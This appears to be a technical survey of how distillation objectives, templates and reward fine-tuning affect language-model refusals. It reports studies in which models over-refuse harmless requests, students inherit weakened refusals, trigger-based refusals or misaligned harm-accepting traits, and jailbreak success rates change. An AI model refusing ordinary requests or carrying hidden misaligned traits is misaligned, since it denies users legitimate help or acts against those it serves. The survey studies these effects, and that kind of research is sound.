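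This reasoning works for plain refusals. A teacher may word a refusal in dozens of ways, and a student that learned only one of them would be just as safe. The reasoning works less well for the other cautious responses described as desirable in the paper, such as a refusal that suggests a safe alternative. If the teacher made such suggestions only occasionally, a mode-seeking student might stop making them. The medical results show no obvious sign of this, since the method scored best on CARES, a benchmark that distinguishes caution from both acceptance and refusal.

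The main results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| | Original model | Policy in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), WildJailbreak | 62.3% | 33.3% | 12.4% |
| ASR, Fortress | 61.0% | 43.2% | 15.4% |
| Harmless requests answered in full, XSTest | 94.4% | 85.2% | 88.8% |

The trained student resisted jailbreaks much better than the original model with the policy in its prompt, which was roughly the student's initial teacher. Mode-seeking could explain this result, but so could two other features of the experiment. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, so the teacher may have become more resistant as the student did. Testing also used the most probable token at every step, so a small shift in probability could switch a model from always complying with a request to always refusing it. The paper's main ablations, which change one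 part of the method at a time, vary the selection and number of training requests but not the divergence, so they don't show whether forward KL would have done worse.

PolicyAlign keeps the requests for which the teacher's response is least likely under the student, relative to the student's own response. In an ablation, the model trained on these requests resisted 88 percent of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 74 percent when the requests were chosen at random. Reverse KL should be slowest on the selected requests, because it is slow to teach a student things it rarely does. But the student's refusals were probably uncommon rather than nearly absent, since the original model already resisted more than a third of these attacks.

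In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) build a teacher that refuses everything, even harmless requests, by copying the model and adding the refusal direction to the copy's internal activations at every token. They then find the 50 tokens that this change most consistently favors, such as "illegal" and "unethical". They train the student on 100 harmful requests, computing reverse KL over only those 50 tokens. Li and colleagues chose reverse KL because it is mode-seeking, which should lead the student to a single, explicit way of refusing.

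The average ASR across seven benchmarks fell from 4.59 to 1.48 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.75 to 3.54 percent for Llama-3-8B. The main results include no test of over-refusal, which would be useful for a student whose teacher refuses everything.

Li and colleagues also tried forward KL and concluded that mode-seeking is better for learning refusals. However, the scores they give for this comparison are averages of a mathematics test and a coding test. Reverse KL scored higher for all four models, with 53.8 percent against 49.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, for example. This is evidence that reverse KL did less damage to other abilities, but it doesn't show that reverse KL taught refusal better.

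Even that advantage may come from restricting the loss to 50 tokens. Suppose the teacher assigns those tokens a combined probability of 2 percent at some position. If the forward KL version used the same restriction, as the description implies, its loss would be lowest when the student put all of its probability on them. The restricted reverse KL is lowest when the student assigns them about 0.7 percent, which is also wrong but would disturb ordinary text much less. Over the full vocabulary, both losses would be lowest at the correct 2 percent.

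### The multilingual comparison

Qin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the divergence affects refusals. Many models refuse harmful requests reliably in English but not in languages with less training data. In their method, the student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali and generates the response. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

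The loss compares student and teacher at each token and gives more weight to positions where the teacher is confident and the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's preferred token. Training uses requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The tests cover those four languages and six others, with 315 requests from MultiJail and 500 from PKU-SafeRLHF in each language.

The ablation compared three divergences in the on-policy version of the method. The figures below are ASRs averaged over the ten languages:

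| | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-3-8B, MultiJail | LLaMA-3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.68% | 22.08% | 21.21% | 15.82% |
| Forward KL | 12.79% | 9.53% | 2.67% | 3.84% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 10.85% | 8.02% | 2.38% | 2.62% |
| Reverse KL | 10.04% | 7.62% | 2.03% | 1.78% |
| Teacher | 5.68% | 5.12% | 3.75% | 3.60% |

Reverse KL did best in all four comparisons and forward KL did worst, as the mode-seeking account predicts for a teacher that usually refuses. The gaps were 2.75 and 1.91 percentage points for Qwen and 0.64 and 2.06 points for LLaMA. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the LLaMA student trained with reverse KL failed less than half as often as the one trained with forward KL. But most of the improvement came from the method rather than the choice of divergence. For Qwen on MultiJail, even forward KL lowered the attack success rate by 8.89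 points.

Qin and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for this comparison. If every response were independent, the 0.64-point gap would be less than two standard errors, and the other three gaps would each be more than three standard errors. The true uncertainty is larger, because each request appears in ten languages and a new training run would give a somewhat different student. The scores also depend on the judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen student trained with reverse KL had an ASR of 7.62 percent when GPT-4o judged its responses and 4.21 percent when GPT-5.5 judged the same responses. A stricter judge might raise every figure without changing the ranking, but the ablation gives only one set of scores.

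The Qwen figures are also hard to interpret because the ASR counts meaningless or irrelevant responses as successful attacks. In Swahili, 60.95 percent of the reverse KL student's MultiJail responses were invalid and only 6.67 percent were unsafe. Those invalid responses account for about 6.1 points of its 10.04 percent average ASR. There is no breakdown for the forward KL student, so its higher ASR could reflect more invalid responses instead of more compliance. This problem barely affects the LLaMA results, where invalid responses were negligible.

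With reverse KL, the LLaMA student was safer than its teacher on both sets of requests, as it would be if it had dropped the teacher's occasional compliance. But mode-seeking can't be the whole explanation, because the forward KL student was also safer than the teacher on MultiJail. The ablation also doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so a student that refused more of everything would score as safer.

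These students were also in a good position to learn, because both already gave safe responses to nearly four-fifths of the MultiJail requests before training. Refusal was therefore not generally rare in them, so the results don't show how well reverse KL would work with a student that almost never refuses.

### Training on the student's text or the teacher's

The safety methods above mostly combine reverse KL with text written by the student, and the source of the text could matter as much as the divergence. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares on-policy and off-policy distillation from SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher that learned safety during pretraining. SafeLM-1.7B learned from web pages that its developers had rewritten to be safer, along with refusal dialogues and educational articles made from the most harmful pages. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model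 of the same size.

After distillation, the student went through standard safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics to test how much of its safety would survive. The student's average ASR rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model that had only the standard safety training. The student also kept more general ability than its teacher, with an average score of 48.20 percent against 27.42 percent.

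Shang and colleagues conclude that this kind of safety transfers best on-policy. But their on-policy version uses reverse KL on the student's text, while their off-policy version uses forward KL on the teacher's, so the comparison can't show whether the KL direction or the source of the text made the difference.

The multilingual experiments help here because Qin and colleagues use reverse KL with both sources of text:

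| ASR on MultiJail | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.41% | 5.94% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.90% | 10.04% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.86% | 2.48% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2.92% | 2.03% |

Training on the student's text helped two of the models a lot and made little difference to the others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher's text gave slightly better results for Qwen-3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B. On-policy training can therefore improve safety without any change in the divergence, but the size of the improvement seems to depend on the model.

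### Refusing teachers with less safe students

Training on a teacher's refusals can also make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, every student model became easier to jailbreak after training on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini.

Training on the teacher's written responses amounts to minimizing forward KL on a sample of its text. The student practices continuing refusals the teacher has begun, but gets no correction after the student itself has started to comply. Some refusals may also discuss a harmful topic at length before declining, which could teach a small model to engage with it. The increase in jailbreaks doesn't by itself distinguish between these explanations.

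Qin and colleagues found a similar failure, which points to broader damage. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on safe responses written by GPT-4o, and its ASR on MultiJail rose from 22.03 to 26.03 percent. In Thai, which was not in the training data, it rose from 51.43 to 95.87 percent. The model's accuracy on a multilingual general knowledge test fell from 32.05 to 24.00 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. The same kind of training lowered LLaMA-3-8B's ASR from 21.21 to 8.48 percent, but it also lowered its general knowledge score from 48.17 to 17.65 percent.

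On-policy training with reverse KL does not always prevent this damage. In another test, Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a reference refusal to copy, in place of the English request and the instruction to reason. The LLaMA-3-8B student's ASR was 11.55 percent, compared with 2.03 percent when trained with the usual teacher, even though a teacher given a refusal to copy should refuse with very high probability. The student's general knowledge score also fell to 18.58 percent. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student learned a shortcut from the leaked answer instead of learning to recognize harmful requests.

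Letting the teacher and student copy each other during training does not necessarily reinforce refusals, and can make attacks more successful. PolicyAlign moved its teacher 1 percent of the way toward the student at each update, with good results. When Qin and colleagues used the same rate with Qwen-3-8B, the ASR on MultiJail was 12.03 percent, compared with 10.04 percent for a fixed teacher. At 5 percent per update, it reached 35.49 percent, well above the 21.68 percent before training.

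The most extreme failure comes from a test in SafeSteer, where Li and colleagues chose the 50 tokens using text from the original Llama-3-8B instead of the teacher that refuses everything. The selected tokens were mostly paragraph breaks and other formatting. After training on them, the student inserted meaningless breaks instead of refusing, and its ASR on JailbreakBench rose from 1 to 75 percent. The teacher still refused everything, but the loss mostly covered formatting instead of refusals.

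### How sequence-level training favors short answers

Reverse KL can also produce too many refusals when it applies to whole responses. Strauss and colleagues trace this to what they call "future agreement bias". For a token with probability p under the teacher and q under the student, one step of sequence-level training changes the token's logit in proportion to

r × q × [ln(p/q) − D(after this token) + D(from this position on)]

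where r is the student's probability of writing the preceding text and each D is the reverse KL over the rest of the response. The last term is the same for every token at that position. The middle term favors tokens after which student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher rarely chooses them.

They prove that this is the same as token-level reverse KL with an altered teacher, whose probabilities are proportional to

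p × e^(−D after this token)

This resembles the earlier result for a student that imitates some groups of answers imperfectly, where the mismatch remained because the student lacked capacity. Here D is the mismatch at the current point in training, so the bias affects even a student that could eventually copy its teacher exactly.

Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student and teacher tend to agree more on what follows "I cannot" than on the rest of a helpful answer. If the teacher refuses a harmless request 17.5 percent of the time, the altered teacher refuses it more than half the time once D is more than ln(0.825/0.175), or about 1.55, higher after an answer than after a refusal. Over a 300-token answer, that is an average difference of about 0.005 per token.

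The bias should fade as the student gets better at imitating the teacher's answers. But a student that has started refusing almost everything rarely answers, so it gets little training on answers. Strauss and colleagues study this problem in a toy task with 15 left-or-right choices, all of which should be left. The teacher chooses left 99.99 percent of the time at each step. But if the first choice is wrong, it chooses at random from then on, as the untrained student does.

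The student therefore agrees with the teacher perfectly after a wrong first choice. After a correct one, D is about 55. The teacher's preference for the correct choice contributes only ln(0.9999/0.0001), or about 9, so sequence-level training pushes the student toward the wrong first choice. In the experiment, a small transformer soon gave nearly all its probability to the wrong first choice and corrected this only after it had learned the later choices.

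For a version of the task where the teacher's error rate shrinks as the path gets longer, they prove that recovery time grows at least exponentially with the square of the number of choices. With token-level training, it grows only slightly faster than the number of choices, whether the loss is forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon.

### The over-refusal experiment

To test this on refusals, Strauss and colleagues sampled 6,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. Each prompt told the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe. Qwen3-8B was the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B the student. They trained the student with each objective for four passes through the data, repeated each run with three random seeds, and used a language model to judge whether responses were refusals.

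The sequence-level student came to refuse nearly all the requests, both harmful and harmless, while its teacher refused 17.5 percent of the harmless ones. The token-level students became more like the teacher, refusing fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. The results were similar on prompts outside the training set. The problem therefore came from applying reverse KL to whole responses.

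Letting the models reason before answering delayed the problem but did not prevent it. With reasoning, the teacher refused 7.5 percent of the harmless requests, but the sequence-level student still ended up refusing nearly all of them. In one example, the student responded "I refuse to answer" to a question about how to get rid of computer viruses, even though it had concluded in its reasoning that the question was safe.

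The researchers repeated the test with Gemma-3-27B as the teacher and Gemma-3-4B as the student. With the original instructions, the student refused 10 percent of harmless requests before training and the teacher refused 32 percent, so copying the teacher correctly would have raised the student's refusal rate. The researchers then reworded the instructions so that the student started at 19.5 percent and the teacher at 12 percent. Correct copying would now have lowered the student's rate, but sequence-level training again led it to refuse nearly all the harmless requests.

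This over-refusal is less of a concern for current models because most on-policy distillation is token-level, but it could affect methods that, like MiniLLM, apply reverse KL to whole responses. Strauss and colleagues think the same bias explains why that kind of training sometimes produces repetitive or very short text. Both models can easily predict repetition, and ending a response early leaves no further tokens on which their predictions could differ.

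The bias can also be useful. In an arithmetic experiment with the Gemma models, the teacher called a calculator in only 1.4 percent of its responses and worked out the answer itself in the rest. Calculator calls are short, and the student trained with sequence-level reverse KL learned to use them for most problems. It was more accurate than the token-level students, which almost never used the calculator.

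The behavior that survives distillation therefore need not be the teacher's most common one. Strauss and colleagues expect that a student told to admit when it doesn't know something might do so too often after sequence-level training. Similarly, if a teacher asks about dosage 5 percent of the time, the student could learn to ask more often, provided the teacher's whole response is one short question. A warning inside a long answer would not benefit in this way, because the student would still have to match the rest of the answer.

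## Distilling on ordinary data: whether refusals survive

Developers often distill on ordinary data, such as general instructions or mathematics problems. If the data contains no harmful prompts, the loss never compares the student with the teacher on refusing harmful requests, so any change in those refusals is a side effect of training on other prompts. The choice of divergence may affect how large this side effect is, but its penalty for dropping a behavior does not explain the side effect.

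### Three students trained on Dolly

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this side effect in three pairs of open models, distilling LLaMA-3.1-8B into LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. All six models were instruction-tuned, and the students refused most harmful requests before distillation.

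The researchers trained the student on Dolly, which pairs everyday instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn, with reference answers. Half of the loss measured the divergence between student and teacher, and the other half measured how poorly the student predicted the reference answers. They trained with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones.

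The researchers were mainly interested in formatting. A chat template wraps each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn begins and ends. The non-chat format puts the same instruction under a plain-text heading. The researchers trained students with each format but ran the main safety tests with the chat template, which a deployed chatbot would use.

Four benchmarks supplied the harmful requests. With forward KL and chat templates, the ASR rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on AdvBench and by 1.5 to 8 points on JailbreakBench. The other two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, also cover reverse KL and, for two students, a combination of both divergences:

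| Student and benchmark | Training template | Before distillation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | Chat | 26.72% | 30.86% | 30.31% | 30.42% |
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | Non-chat | 26.72% | 27.36% | 28.11% | 26.78% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | Chat | 12.18% | 39.75% | 26.63% | 26.38% |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | Non-chat | 12.18% | 29.81% | 12.56% | 12.50% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Chat | 16.04% | 51.36% | 41.29% | 38.11% |
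| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Non-chat | 16.04% | 19.18% | 18.86% | 18.94% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | Chat | 11.56% | 19.56% | 16.88% | 13.94% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | Non-chat | 11.56% | 14.25% | 13.75% | 13.56% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | Chat | 36.29% | 40.99% | 40.00% | – |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | Non-chat | 36.29% | 34.93% | 32.96% | – |
| Qwen, HarmBench | Chat | 17.69% | 30.81% | 29.38% | – |
| Qwen, HarmBench | Non-chat | 17.69% | 17.81% | 18.38% | – |

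Reverse KL gave a lower ASR than forward KL in ten of the twelve comparisons, and an ASR less than a point higher in the other two. If mode-seeking were the main threat to refusals, forward KL should have given the lower ASR.

Most of the differences are too small to show that reverse KL is safer. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, so chance could produce gaps of a few points, and only Gemma's 10-point gap stands out. The LLaMA gaps on HarmBench are larger, but the 29.81 percent ASR for the forward KL student trained without chat templates looks oddly high. Reverse KL, the combined loss and plain fine-tuning on Dolly all gave between 12 and 13 percent. Using chat templates for half of the forward KL examples lowered the ASR to 23.06 percent, even though chat templates usually made students less safe. An unusual training run or evaluation might explain this.

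Reverse KL could cause less damage on ordinary data. Strauss and colleagues found that it mostly raises the probability of tokens the student already favors, so it may move the student less from its original behavior. Budathoki and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Why the template often mattered more

The choice of chat or non-chat template changed the ASR more than the choice of divergence did, except for LLaMA on HarmBench. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, switching from non-chat to chat templates raised the ASR by 32 points under forward KL and 22 points under reverse KL, while switching between the two divergences changed it by at most 10 points. For Qwen on HarmBench, the template changed the ASR by 11 to 13 points and the divergence changed it by less than 2.

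When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students on Dolly's answers alone, without a teacher and using chat templates, Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.18 percent and Qwen's on HarmBench rose to 31.94 percent, both slightly higher than for any distilled version. Half of the distillation loss also trained the students on Dolly's answers, so that half may account for much of the drop in refusals.

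The teacher's template mattered too. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench under forward KL was:

| | Teacher: non-chat | Teacher: chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Student: non-chat** | 19.18% | 16.90% |
| **Student: chat** | 18.33% | 51.36% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but these figures suggest that it is the combination of the student's and teacher's templates. A student with a chat template stayed close to its original 16.04 percent when its teacher had a non-chat template, even though half of its loss still trained it on Dolly's answers in chat format. The teacher's probabilities apparently offset most of the damage those answers would have caused alone.

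When the chat templates matched, the teacher may have added to the damage. An appendix lists the teachers as fine-tuned models, and in a separate test, fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B with chat templates raised its ASR on SORRY-Bench from 12.05 to 46.36 percent. A student that closely copied such a teacher might not stay safe.

Non-chat training also preserves refusals less well than it appears to in the main results. On SORRY-Bench with non-chat prompts, the Gemma student trained on non-chat data had an ASR of 40.99 percent, compared with 19.92 percent for the original model. The non-chat Qwen student had an ASR of 57.65 percent, compared with 54.09 percent for the chat-trained Qwen student. Part of the loss of refusals therefore seems tied to the training format, and a developer who tests only the chat format could miss it.

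The study has other limits as a test of mode-seeking. It trained on fixed text, so it does not show what happens when students learn from their own responses. The students had already learned to refuse, so the study tests only whether they keep refusing. The researchers added reverse KL to check whether the template effect was general, and they did not run a controlled search for the best settings under each divergence. A benchmark's average ASR also does not show whether a student lost refusals it gave only a minority of the time or refusals it gave almost every time.

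### Changes in the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues examined each model's refusal direction to see whether the damage extended beyond the wording of responses. They computed this direction as the model's average internal activations on harmful SORRY-Bench requests minus its average on harmless Dolly prompts.

They then compared each forward KL student with its original model in two ways. Cosine similarity measures how far the direction has turned, where 1 means unchanged and 0 means at a right angle to the original. Separation is the distance between the average harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, as a share of the original distance.

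| Student | Similarity, chat | Similarity, non-chat | Separation, chat | Separation, non-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 | 48% | 96% |
| LLaMA | 0.75 | 0.97 | 91% | 102% |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 | 70% | 93% |

Chat-template training turned the direction much further in every model and, in Gemma, halved the separation. This fits the ASR results for Gemma and Qwen, but it fits those for LLaMA less well. LLaMA's non-chat student kept its direction almost intact, yet its measured ASR on HarmBench more than doubled.

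The harmless prompts also complicate the measurement. They came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the researchers presented them in chat format. A chat-trained student was trained on similar prompts in that format, so its activations on them may have shifted for reasons unrelated to refusal.

A small intervention gives more direct evidence that the direction still matters after distillation. On 40 harmful requests, adding the original model's direction to the activations of the non-chat students lowered their ASR from 15 to 5 percent for LLaMA, from 7.5 to 0 percent for Gemma, and from 12.5 to 0 percent for Qwen. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for reverse KL, so it is unknown whether it preserves the direction better.

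### Refusals tied to a trigger

A teacher may refuse only certain unusual prompts, none of which appear in the student's training data. Whether the student can still learn to refuse them depends on how much of the teacher's output it sees. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial behavior in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, training teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular trigger and to answer all others normally. The teachers refused at least 98.5 percent of requests with the trigger, so refusal was their usual answer to a rare kind of prompt.

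The students started from ordinary models without this behavior. They trained on either 3,000 Dolly questions or 3,000 number sequences, with no examples of refusing in response to the trigger. In one version, the student learned from the teacher's written responses. In the other, it used a KL loss to match the probabilities of the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The average refusal rates on requests with a trigger, across four students and four triggers, were:

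| | Number sequences | Dolly questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Teacher's text | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 9.9% | 31.0% |

Training on the teacher's text transferred essentially none of the behavior, while training on its full probabilities transferred a substantial part. A written response contains only the token chosen at each position. The full probabilities also reflect how the teacher's special training changed the likelihood of the alternatives, even on prompts without the trigger.

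The highest refusal rate was 85.5 percent, for a student with the same architecture and size as its teacher, Gemma-4B. The trigger in that case consisted of words common in the distillation data. With the other three triggers, which did not consist of such words, the same student still refused 41.5 to 46 percent of the time. Smaller students refused less often, and Qwen3-0.6B never exceeded 19 percent. Most results come from a single training run, and the experiment did not compare divergences.

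The wording of the refusals also changed. None of the students repeated the teacher's fixed refusal sentence, so a search for it would have found no transfer. Some students instead described the trigger as a typing error or an invalid part of the request.

Matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts might therefore help a student learn refusals that never appear in its training data. But safety refusals depend on the meaning of a request, so they may not transfer the way a response to a fixed trigger does.

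### When the teacher's refusals are weak

A general weakness in the teacher can pass to a student through text that could not transmit a specific trigger. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to varying degrees by altering their internal activations. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each weakened teacher's answers to harmless prompts. Such transfer is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

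Control students trained on answers from the unaltered teachers, so the researchers could calculate how much of the weakening passed on:

transfer ratio = (student's ASR − control student's ASR) ÷ (weakened teacher's ASR − original teacher's ASR)

On 100 harmful requests, the control students had attack success rates (ASRs) of 2 percent for Llama and 6 percent for Qwen. Llama showed a threshold. Its student's ASR was only 5 percent when the teacher's was 45 percent, but rose to 25 percent when the teacher's was 94 percent, a transfer ratio of 0.25. Qwen showed no threshold. Its student's ASR was 25 percent when the teacher's was 59 percent, and 60 percent when the teacher's was 92 percent, a ratio of 0.61.

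These increases are well outside the sampling error for the control students. But the researchers did not alter the teachers in random directions for comparison, so training on the output of any altered model could cause some of the effect.

These students learned from their teachers' text, which leaves open whether on-policy reverse KL transmits such traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that it does. They fine-tuned teachers to give harmful advice or other misaligned responses in a narrow area, then distilled them into copies of the original model using harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rates of misaligned responses were:

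| | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students, supervised fine-tuning on teacher's text | 57.6% |
| Students, off-policy forward KL | 71.5% |
| Students, on-policy reverse KL | 67.2% |

The two distillation methods differ in both the divergence and the source of the text, so the 4-point gap does not show the effect of either one alone. Reverse KL still did not prevent the transfer, and the student did not need to produce misaligned text during training for the transfer to occur. In a test on another model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers removed misaligned student responses before each update, and the final rate was about the same.

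The choice of prompts mattered much more than the method. When mathematics problems replaced general prompts, the Llama students' average rate was below 32 percent under all three methods, even though each pass included more than six times as many examples. Training on mathematics data may therefore transfer fewer of a teacher's bad behaviors, and perhaps fewer of its good ones. On general prompts, an aligned teacher restored misaligned students to nearly their original behavior under all three methods.

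Most of this evidence involves closely related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) similarly found on-policy transfer of a preference for particular animals between a teacher and student with the same base model.

Transfer can also cross model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk human harm to meet a business goal. They used reverse KL to distill each version into two smaller models, training on the smaller models' own answers to knowledge questions. In later workplace scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option 28.4 percent of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8 percent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the rates were 33.4 and 42.5 percent.

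In the main experiments, where students trained on text from their teachers, the two teachers' students did not differ consistently on the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The teachers also barely differed on these benchmarks. A distilled model can thus become less cautious in its decisions while refusing harmful requests about as often as before.

### Keeping harmful prompts in the mix

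Among experiments that include harmful prompts, the over-refusal experiment by Strauss and colleagues is the closest to the Dolly study. In it, token-level training moved the student's refusal rates toward the teacher's under all three divergences. Half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones used the elaborate wording typical of jailbreak attempts.

The result is evidence that reverse KL does not generally remove refusals, but the conditions favored keeping them. Every prompt included a reminder to refuse unsafe requests, and half of the roughly 6,000 training prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary instruction data. If the share were 1 percent, there would be only about 60 harmful prompts. These two experiments did not test whether 60 would be enough to offset the side effects of the other 5,900, or whether the answer depends on the divergence.

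## Fine-tuning with rewards: refusals, admissions of ignorance and forgetting

Like on-policy distillation, reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on text the model has just written, and the usual version also minimizes a reverse KL. But in RL, the reward and the starting model together define the distribution to match, instead of a teacher, so a refusal can disappear because the reward penalizes it.

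### The target distribution that a reward creates

RL on language models usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β · KL(model‖starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Write π for the probability that the model gives to a response, π₀ for the starting model's probability and R for the reward. Both terms are averages over the model's own responses, so we can combine them:

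objective = −β × average of ln[π / (π₀ · e^(R/β))]

The product π₀ · e^(R/β) does not add up to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, the target:

target = π₀ · e^(R/β) / Z

The objective then equals −β · KL(model‖target) + β ln Z. Training cannot change Z, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the target.

Suppose the starting model refuses a borderline request 5 percent of the time, complying earns 0.5 more reward than refusing, and β is 0.1. The odds of refusing in the target are (0.05/0.95) × e^(−5), or about 0.00035, so the target's refusal rate is about 0.035 percent. Minimizing forward KL to the same target would also give a refusal rate of 0.035 percent, so the reward removes this refusal, not the direction of the KL.

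The direction does matter in the penalty itself. If a developer penalizes KL(starting model‖model) instead, the target changes. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives it as β · π₀ / (Λ − R), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the same reward difference of 0.5, the target's refusal rates are:

| β | Starts at 5%, reverse KL penalty | Starts at 5%, forward KL penalty | Starts at 99%, reverse KL penalty | Starts at 99%, forward KL penalty |
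|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.035% | 0.84% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.10% | practically 0 | 2.0% |

As β shrinks, the probability of a refusal that the reward disfavors falls exponentially under a reverse KL penalty but only in proportion to β under a forward KL penalty. The forward penalty therefore better preserves the rare refusal, although at β = 0.1 it is worse at preserving the firm one. Developers may not know which penalty they are using. The paper notes that GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, may estimate the forward KL even though its designers meant to use the reverse.

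The last two columns show that a reward can remove a model's usual answer as well as a rare one. Distillation from a firmly refusing teacher doesn't carry this danger. A reward can also make a rare answer the usual one. If refusing earned 0.5 more than complying, a 5 percent refusal rate would rise to 89 percent at β = 0.1 under the standard reverse KL penalty.

### Collapse by design

The same paper makes a general argument that RL often loses variety because its target has little variety to begin with. For any two responses, the usual target changes their relative probability by a simple rule:

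ratio in the target = ratio in the starting model × e^(reward difference/β)

With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response over the other by more than 10⁴³. If a scoring system gave slightly higher scores to answers without a warning, the target would contain almost no warnings.

When two responses earn equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the original ratio of their probabilities, whatever the value of β. If a model adds a warning to 5 percent of its correct answers and the reward depends only on correctness, warnings should stay at 5 percent of correct answers. This is the best case for a behavior that doesn't affect the reward, and even then the rarer response doesn't become more common relative to the other.

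Real training can fall short of even that. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, so either the starting model already strongly favored one answer or training pushed it further toward one answer than it should have.

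*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers one explanation for why training can go past the target, which applies when a model cannot represent the target exactly. With a small enough β, any advantage in average reward outweighs any difference in how far two models have moved from the starting model. As derived earlier for distillation, dropping a refusal that has 5 percent probability adds 0.051 to the reverse KL, which the objective multiplies by β. At β = 0.001, one extra correct answer in about 20,000 would offset this penalty. With a forward KL penalty and a refusal rate that falls to one in a million, it would take about one in 2,000. The small penalty under reverse KL therefore contributes to the loss of refusals here, but only because dropping them raises the average reward.

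Other work also attributes collapse mainly to the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* earlier called the standard RL objective flawed for the same reason.

If the reward is the cause, changing it should help. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests MARA, a method that gives extra reward to good responses the starting model rarely produces, so that the target distribution makes all good responses equally likely. In the task with two valid answers, 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both almost equally often. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with MARA, depending on the KL penalty,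 compared with 4.0 under GRPO. MARA would preserve a refusal only if the refusal scored above the threshold for a good response, so it would not protect refusals if the reward treated them all as failures.

### Admissions of ignorance

The clearest evidence that RL removes a cautious fallback comes from mathematics. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earned 0. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001).

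They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems that lacked a necessary fact. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance on 30 percent of one set of these problems before training and 8 percent after. Admissions fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

The target formula explains only part of this. On a problem that the model sometimes solves, a correct answer earns more reward than "I don't know", so the target contains almost no admissions of ignorance. On an unanswerable question, a guess and an admission would both earn 0, so the target would keep the starting model's rates of each. But standard training included no unanswerable questions. The models apparently learned to guess on answerable problems and then did the same on unanswerable ones, a side effect like the loss of refusals after distillation on ordinary instructions.

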